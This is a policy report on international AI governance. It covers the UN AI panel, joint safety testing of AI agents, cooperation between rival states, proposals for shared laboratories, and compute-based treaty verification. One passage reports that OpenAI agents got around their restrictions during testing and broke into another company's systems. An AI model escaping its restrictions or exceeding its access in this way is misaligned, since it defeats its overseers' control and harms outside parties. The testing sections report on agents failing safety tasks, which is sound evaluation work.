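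The panel can respond within three months, but the Dialogue it reports to meets once a year. The brief on AI agents came out 13 days after the co-chairs' summary, too late for the first Dialogue. The Security Council discussed frontier AI two days after the brief appeared, but the panel's next formal presentation to the Dialogue will be at the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The Dialogue's second session has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates the review to September 2027. The General Assembly may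 also decide then whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

The Dialogue can hear evidence, compare national policies and name priorities. It can't adopt a treaty, fine a company, inspect a laboratory or discuss military AI. The co-chairs wrote the first summary of the meeting themselves, and governments did not negotiate its text. Any common understandings reached in 2027 would carry more weight because governments would have agreed to them, but they would still not be binding. Even a General Assembly resolution based on them would only recommend action to states.

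Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, called binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that the Dialogue's universal membership gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator, which critics also say of soft law in general. That problem would remain even if the political climate improved.

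### Is there enough evidence to assess?

AI research lacks the settled body of evidence that climate science has. Many of the works the UN panel cites are preprints (papers released before peer review) or documents from AI companies. A finding about one model may also be out of date once the company releases the next.

A scientific assessment can be useful before the evidence is complete, provided that the panel is honest about what is missing. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC expected it would take a decade or more to detect the human effect on climate unequivocally in observations. Governments still adopted the UN climate convention two years later. The UN panel on AI lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One of them is whether AI governance instruments work, which is consistent with the limited evidence on voluntary codes.

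By 1990, climate scientists understood the physics of greenhouse gases well enough to predict the direction of climate change. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting what the next model will be able to do, so a panel on AI depends more on test results.

Companies hold most of those results. Outsiders can examine a private model only as far as its developer lets them, whereas anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel is mandated to synthesise existing research and can't order a company to produce any.

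A panel can still combine what different companies and countries know. The panel points out in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Mandatory reporting would help, and the EU will require it for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. National testing institutes could also produce new evidence together. Without such sources, the panel is likely to learn most about the companies that disclose most, which could make secretive companies look safer than open ones.

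### Politics and independence

The UN panel was designed to avoid the IPCC's political fights. During the negotiations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and more say over nominations, but richer countries strongly opposed any such influence. As a result, governments do not approve the panel's text, and a delegate who dislikes a finding about AI agents can say that 40 individuals wrote it and no government agreed to it.

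Governments could still influence the panel indirectly, because they appoint its members, provide much of its money and may reconsider its mandate in 2027. The founding resolution also contains little detail on working methods, since governments could not agree on them, whereas the IPCC has detailed rules on how authors prepare and approve a report.

Companies and the UN itself could influence the panel too. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They know things about frontier AI that outsiders don't, but their employers have a stake in what the panel says. The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat, although member states did not want to entrust it with the secretariat. The UN states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

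An independent panel still has to choose which questions to address. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the July report treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and desirable. The panel warns that a few companies control AI, then discusses remedies such as attracting private investment and building local data centres. McNeil points out that a country could build such a centre through a domestic firm and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

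The panel does recognise that access is different from control, and warns that countries relying on foreign models and infrastructure may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It also can't prescribe policy, so it could not have called for breaking up large companies. But it does not always keep to that rule. It says that "proactive investment is needed" to include more languages and cultures, and it calls a UN-based platform a promising place for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. A report that can include those suggestions could also set out the downsides of wider adoption for a country that can't build its own AI, and what the country could do instead.

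## How states could share safety research and testing

A scientific panel can only summarise evidence that others have produced. Governments could produce more of this evidence together, and they can choose how much to share. The table begins with the arrangement that requires the least from governments.

| Arrangement | What members put in | Who gets the results | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
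| Published findings | Papers, data and code | Everyone | Techniques that also make AI more capable |
| Common test methods | Staff time and experience | Everyone, if members publish the methods | Ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities |
| Joint tests of a model | Testers, test questions and access to the model | Members in full, others in summary | Secret test questions and the model's weaknesses |
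| Pooled computing power | Money, chips and electricity | The research teams that use it | Private data and experiments |
| One joint laboratory | Money, scientists and access to frontier models | Members, and the public if the laboratory publishes | Copies of models and the methods behind them |
| One laboratory with a monopoly | All of the above, plus a promise not to do such work elsewhere | The laboratory, then members once it judges sharing safe | The most capable models in the world |

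The main body for this work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has got as far as joint tests.

### Published findings and common methods

A lot of sharing happens without any agreement between governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

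Researchers can't take back a published finding, so they have to decide beforehand what to leave out. According to AISI, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that testers should explain their purpose and methods but withhold some details, including test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the most effective ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Keeping the questions secret also keeps them out of the training data of later models.

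Common methods are harder to agree on than they sound, because some parts of a test should be identical for every model and others should not. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, recommends always grading answers in the same way. But to find out the most a model can do, testers may need different prompts for different models, since a prompt that suits one can make another look less able than it is. They should then record each change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

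The guide covers only tests that a computer can grade, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a company should release the model.

States also pursue national interests in this technical work. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promised that the Center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

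### What the network's joint tests found

The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran its first joint test as a pilot in November 2024. According to the network, members tested a model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results. The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The test also compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). One lesson of these exercises was that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

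The network's third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Participants gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools, in nine languages including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote some of the new tasks, and six countries translated the tests and checked the results in their own languages.

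The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Even for the best combinations of model and risk, the pass rate was only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two exercises used different models and tasks. Still, a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may do something harmful when it has tools.

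The participants also tested whether AI models could grade the agents. One grader disagreed with human checkers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An institute that relied on them alone would probably overstate how safe an agent was. In its 2026 guide, the network therefore tells testers to check automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

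Britain led the part on cyberattacks, which used two openly available models and two public sets of hacking tasks. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave each model ten attempts at every task, then varied the settings. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. More random output made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. The agents had run into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Such faults matter for safety because an agent that fails to hack a broken test machine may succeed against a working one.

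The findings are useful for deciding how to test models, which was the aim of the exercise. They are less useful to a government that wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous, because the network did not name the models. The exercise also provides little evidence about whether companies would let an international team test an unreleased frontier model. The cyber testers used models that anyone could download, so they did not need permission.

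The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every current member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The American institute has worked more closely with its British counterpart. In 2024 the two allies tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, which gave them access that the full network did not need for its own exercises.

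### Which research rivals can share

A state that shares safety research may also help others build better AI. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also made models much more useful. Testers looking for the limits of a model's abilities may also discover a better way to use it. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products.

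Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four dangers in working with a rival:

- The research could make the most advanced AI more capable, whoever builds it.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares it.
- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in the power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

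They then apply these four tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Main dangers | What is safer to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to confirm claims about AI | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Methods developed in the open, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols, or agreed procedures | States and companies steer the rules in their own favour | Definitions of an incident and criteria for safety plans |
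| Infrastructure, such as chips and software | Partners misuse the chips or tamper with the software | General testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot |
| Evaluations of models | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about weapons | Work on making tests reliable, and tests for false or biased content |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" rates verification and protocols as easier areas for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Although verification sounds highly sensitive, a method for confirming how much compute a company used does not help anybody build a better model. Rivals also have a reason to develop such methods together, because neither side would trust a device that the other had designed alone. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear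 tests during the Cold War.

Safety methods are easiest to share when they can be separated from the technology they make safer. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. American officials could explain the early versions without revealing how their weapons worked. Some AI safety methods can be separated in the same way, but training on human feedback can't, because it makes a model a better product as well as a safer one.

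Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of sharing in each area and leave the benefits for later work. Their ranking shows what is safest to share, which may not be what is most worth sharing. Protocols are low-risk partly because they contain little the other side does not already know. Sharing evaluations is riskier, but if two rivals both had reliable tests for loss of control, they would know much more about a danger that threatens them both.

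Within the riskier areas, the danger of sharing information depends largely on how specific it is. The network's public guide includes general advice on drawing out a model's full abilities, which any competent laboratory probably knows already. Sharing a specific technique for getting a model to design a pathogen would be far more dangerous.

### Pooled computing power and the CERN model

Some safety research needs more compute than a university can afford, so states could pay for a shared cluster of chips. A member could use those chips to build something harmful, but the other members would have a better chance of noticing because they also run the cluster. The cluster would also be a good place to test verification methods before any treaty depended on them.

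The next step is to bring the scientists together as well, as CERN does. Twelve European states founded the laboratory in the 1950s to study particle physics. Its convention confines it to pure research, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, describes how the rest of the arrangement works:

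- Each member's contribution depends on its average national income over the latest three years and on the programmes it joins.
- Each member has one vote, however much it pays, and the governing council usually reaches consensus.
- No member has a right to get its money back in the form of contracts for its own companies.
- Several members ran down their national laboratories and sent the money and staff to CERN.

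Frazier argues that AI lacks the conditions that made CERN possible. CERN's founders were neighbours with similar values, at a time when governments were unusually willing to set up international bodies. They also agreed on the laboratory's purpose, and its results were of little use to armies or companies, whereas AI is valuable to both. The United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China, and rules on who may work on sensitive research complicate even its cooperation with Japan. Frazier therefore prefers a body like the IPCC, and governments have since created one, the UN panel.

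This is a strong argument against a joint laboratory that builds frontier AI, and it is stronger still because AI models can be copied. A state that leaves CERN can't take the collider with it, but a dishonest employee could carry a copy of a model out on a disk. Open publication does little harm to CERN's members but could be reckless for a laboratory that works on dangerous models.

The argument is weaker against a laboratory with a narrower purpose, such as improving tests or developing verification methods. States could join it without giving up their national AI programmes, and it could publish much of its work. It would be less like CERN but much easier to set up.

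Particle physics also shows how sharing can save money. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding an American collider, while CERN was planning a similar machine for about an eighth of the cost. The United States could let Europe build the collider and still learn from the results, but few governments would be as willing to let someone else build the most powerful AI.

Joint projects can also be very slow. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, was nine years behind schedule in 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. An AI laboratory delayed that long would miss most of the systems it was meant to study.

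### Access to models, researchers and money

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would study frontier models without necessarily building them, so it depends on companies giving its researchers access to their models. Companies have good reason to hesitate, because a visitor might copy a model, collect its answers to build an imitation, or learn how the company trained it.

Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers only the model access their work requires. People developing safety tests may only need to send a model questions over the internet. Those studying its internal workings need the weights, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model. The project could also divide information among its staff and review work before publication, as long as enough outside scientists could still check the results.

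Older models are not always good enough for safety research, though. In 2026, OpenAI agents got around their restrictions while the company was still training and testing them. Researchers who could study only the previous generation might have learned of the problem only after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

The second shortage is of experienced safety researchers, many of whom work at the companies that build frontier AI. Ho and colleagues worry that moving them to an international project would leave those companies with too few people who understand the dangers, so they suggest joint appointments. These would also help with access, but they would create a conflict of interest if the project ever had to criticise a researcher's other employer. Frazier is more optimistic about recruitment because an international body could hire from many countries, including people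 who would not work for a foreign government.

The cost depends mostly on whether the project tests models or trains them. In the network's cyber exercise, ten attempts at a task used at most 25 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that is $25 per task, plus the wages of the people who prepared the test and read the results. A large shared research facility costs far more. The American task force that designed a National AI Research Resource for about 19,000 users wanted $2.6 billion for it, and Frazier thought even that might soon be too little.

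Training frontier models costs far more. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, nearly 400 times the task force's figure. A group of medium-sized countries could afford a good testing laboratory but could not stay at the frontier without the United States, China or the companies.

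### One secure laboratory with a monopoly

Some proposals try to prevent leaks by allowing the most dangerous research in only one place. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a plan for the world's only advanced AI facility. The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for safer designs that could do the same things. If it could prove a design safe, it would slowly make that design more capable; otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

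The building would resemble a nuclear weapons laboratory. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and staff would work in separate groups and know only what their own work required. They would undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would also have to promise not to work on similar AI after they left, which would put off some of the people the laboratory most needed. *Taking control* (2023), which also sets out the plan, adds security clearances and regular searches for weaknesses in the facility's defences.

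The consortium's laboratory would vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, even those from member states. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method for getting the same ability out of a much smaller model, which would be easier to control. Anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models might get a far more powerful system.

This makes the consortium safer but weakens the reason for joining it. A government would give up its own advanced AI and have to trust the laboratory's account of what it could not see. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy and centralisation could slow safety research, since several independent groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories might be a compromise, though a somewhat less secure one. To stop advanced AI development elsewhere, they would have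 cloud providers block training runs above a compute threshold and governments restrict the supply of AI chips, but they do not address whether states would accept this or what laws it would require.

States considered something similar in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also do its own research, partly because inspectors who did not understand the latest science could miss a violation.

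The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also rejected Baruch's demand that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

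MAGIC would face the same argument about who goes first. The leading country would want a working laboratory and reliable checks before it stopped its own projects, while its rivals would fear it was using the delay to get further ahead. The problem is harder now in one respect. The American government owned the nuclear technology it was offering to share in 1946, but private companies own today's AI technology, so governments would have to buy them out, hire them or order them to stop.

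### Intelsat as a less equal model

The research organisation Forethought thinks a commercial precedent fits AI better. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies built the first global satellite communications system. The United States could have built it alone, but chose a shared system because that would do more to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

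The members signed interim agreements in 1964, only two years after Congress passed the law that started the project. They invested money and in return got satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

Each country's votes depended on its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to persuade at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about matters such as the budget or launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. The United States accepted less power in the permanent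 agreements of 1973, which capped its share at 40% and moved management away from COMSAT.

In 2026 Forethought used this history to draft a tentative design for an "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier AI models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major steps, such as releasing a model's weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

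Unlike MAGIC, this project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It would aim to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Forethought accepts that this would bring advanced AI sooner. If the project lost its lead, or its members refused to slow down, it would have made the race faster and more dangerous.

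It would also be extremely expensive. The founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so for a $1 trillion training run the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders about $150 billion between them. Investors and other countries would have to provide most of the rest.

The smaller partners would need some protection against an American takeover. Forethought suggests putting half of the data centres outside the United States, with switches that would let the leaders of the founding states shut them down. The project would also encrypt each model and give every founding state part of it, so that unlocking it would require two-thirds of them to agree. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a model normally has to be unlocked before it can run, and a government that controls the building might then find a way to copy it.

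The allies might also get less information than they expected. American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information about military satellites. Armed forces could run separate satellites for secret communications, but a general-purpose AI model can serve a company and an army equally well. Similar rules could therefore restrict much of the knowledge the partners had joined to get.

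## How limits on dangerous AI would be checked

A government that limits its own AI companies needs to know whether rival governments are doing the same. How good the checks must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating, according to the formula for the required chance of detection. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let China and the United States cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each could be more confident that the other was complying.

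Verification has five main steps:

1. States define exactly what they are limiting.
2. Each state declares the chips, data centres and training runs that the rule covers.
3. Other states, or an agency, compare the declarations with independent evidence.
4. Inspectors check declared sites and visit suspicious ones.
5. The states try to settle any remaining doubts.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States covers all five in detail. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would collect declarations, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical rules. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

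### Defining the limit

The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would need to act before a model met that definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting training compute, which inspectors can check in advance.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft treaty |
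|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

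The separate rule on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could forbid large modifications to them.

A numerical limit would leave states less to argue about than a word such as "dangerous". But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect verification of a compute limit would not show that the limit makes anyone safer. Showing that would take a separate analysis. The technical body would test permitted models partly to find out whether the thresholds were still low enough.

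### How long a forbidden training run takes

A simple formula shows how quickly a group of chips could reach the limit:

**time = threshold / (chips × operations per second × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them do 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 156 million seconds, or about five years.

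The draft treaty lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total capacity, without monitoring. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that the cluster would need two years rather than five to reach the limit, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. Either wait would be impractical for most people.

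A large data centre of 2026 with the capacity of a million H100s would do 4 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes. A million H100s would draw 700 megawatts, at 700 watts each.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | When the draft expects authorities to have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | Day 100 |
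| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | Day 1 |

Large data centres need constant monitoring, because an inspector who visited the largest once a month could easily miss a forbidden run. Very small clusters only need to be found within a year or two. Medium-sized clusters are the hardest to police, because one with 300 H100s may be hard to find yet could reach the limit in about three months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

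### Declaring chips and training runs

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to give the technical body a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

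Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Inspectors would then have fewer places to watch.

New chips should be easier to count than old ones because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The technical body would track each chip from the factory to the data centre. China is building its own supply chain, which would need the same monitoring.

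States would also declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. A company in Brazil would therefore need permission from two foreign governments to train a model well below the current frontier, unless the technical body had exempted its kind of work, such as medical technology. The inspectors could not take data away, which would give the company's trade secrets some protection.

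*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for such an agreement. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their long-range nuclear weapons were, shared data from missile tests and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years. A state can lie in a declaration, but others can check the specific claims it makes.

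### Comparing declarations with other evidence

Baker and colleagues write that inspectors need to answer two questions: whether owners are using declared chips as they say they are, and whether a state has chips it did not declare. Inspectors cannot answer both with certainty from any single kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Who bought AI chips, and how many | Where the chips are now and what they are doing |
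| Power use | Sites that use as much electricity as a large data centre | What the electricity is for, or where small clusters are |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, electrical substations and waste heat | The computing work inside |
| Records of computing work | Whether chips did the work that their owner declared | Chips that nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, projects and false records | That all is well, if nobody comes forward |

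Monitoring power use works best for detecting the biggest data centres. One H100 chip draws about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants also use a lot of power, so unusually high demand is a reason to visit a site rather than proof of a violation.

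*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres appear difficult to find. Sales records are a good start, since even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a known supplier, but they are already incomplete. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them in one place could reach the treaty's limit in seven hours.

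Inspectors could check declared chips by rerunning a small sample of their work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also compare a data centre's power use with the work its owner reported. If the chips used far more electricity than that work required, the owner would have to explain the difference.

Collecting evidence from people needs the least new technology. A large secret project would involve researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting, and offer their families asylum. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are relatively simple to set up, but that their effect is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

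Several imperfect checks can be effective together. Suppose three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching a secret training run in time. All three would miss it about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so at least one would catch it about 78% of the time. In the earlier example of a breakout that nobody could reverse, a 50% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. Real checks are less independent, because cameras, power meters and reruns would all miss a site that nobody knew about. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining devices inside and outside the chips with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

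### Inspections and unresolved doubts

At declared sites, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also limit how fast chips exchange data. With 2025 methods, training a model needed much faster connections than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not train large ones. If the technical body could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

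Sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but it would give inspectors the least access to some of the places that rivals worry about most.

The draft allows short-notice visits, called challenge inspections, to suspicious sites. Once the Executive Council approved a visit, the host state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. The host state and the state that requested the visit would both have to accept each inspector. No state would have to accept more than 20 of these visits a year unless the Council changed the limit.

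The approval rule is a serious weakness. The Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, because a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts and giving them everything the technical body learns. A refusal would also look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

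Many doubts will have innocent explanations, such as a late update to the register. A state with a concern would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but even five may be too long, because an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in less than three. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Council could ask for more documents, hold closed technical meetings and decide whether there was a violation. A state with strong evidence could request a challenge inspection straight away, but it would still need the Council's consent.

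China and the United States do not yet have a much simpler arrangement, an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed one in September 2026. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the two governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

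### What nuclear inspections suggest

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have noted that the agency took decades to gain its present powers. Its first safeguards document, issued in 1961, four years after its founding, covered only smaller reactors. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency checked the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors stronger powers to look for undeclared material and activities in states that accept it.

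Forty years would be far too long for AI, but the history does not show that inspections must take that long. There were few reactors to inspect in 1957, and states strengthened the rules after Iraq exposed a specific gap. An AI treaty could give inspectors power over undeclared sites from the start, as the MIRI draft does. Two rivals can also begin inspecting each other soon after a treaty takes effect, as they did under START, although that treaty followed nine years of on-and-off negotiations.

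The IAEA's work is also evidence that constant monitoring is possible at large scale. The agency watches more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Relatively few buildings hold the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues, so the number of large sites need not be an obstacle.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of an IAEA for AI often say that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material and that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. They also note that no event has united governments about the danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did. But Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

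A 2023 analysis by Mauricio Baker, included in the review, is the main reply to the critics. Baker, who later led the study of verification methods, argues that checking AI might be no harder than the checks states have already managed for nuclear weapons, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and states develop the methods early. Chips are somewhat like enriched uranium because they are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, but they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

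### Where AI is harder to check

Inspectors can't recover every copy of a published model, whereas a state that wants enriched uranium has to make it or get it from someone who already has it. The draft treaty therefore aims to stop anyone from training dangerous models, but this can't address models that already exist. The longer states wait to adopt a treaty, the more capable the models that inspectors can't recover will be.

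Better algorithms cause a second problem, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ / 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹, in five years. That is less than half the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Sixteen H100s could then train the model in about a week, compared with five years today.

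The technical body could lower the thresholds, and in an emergency its head could lower them immediately for thirty days. But if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research, such as work on more efficient training and better AI chips.

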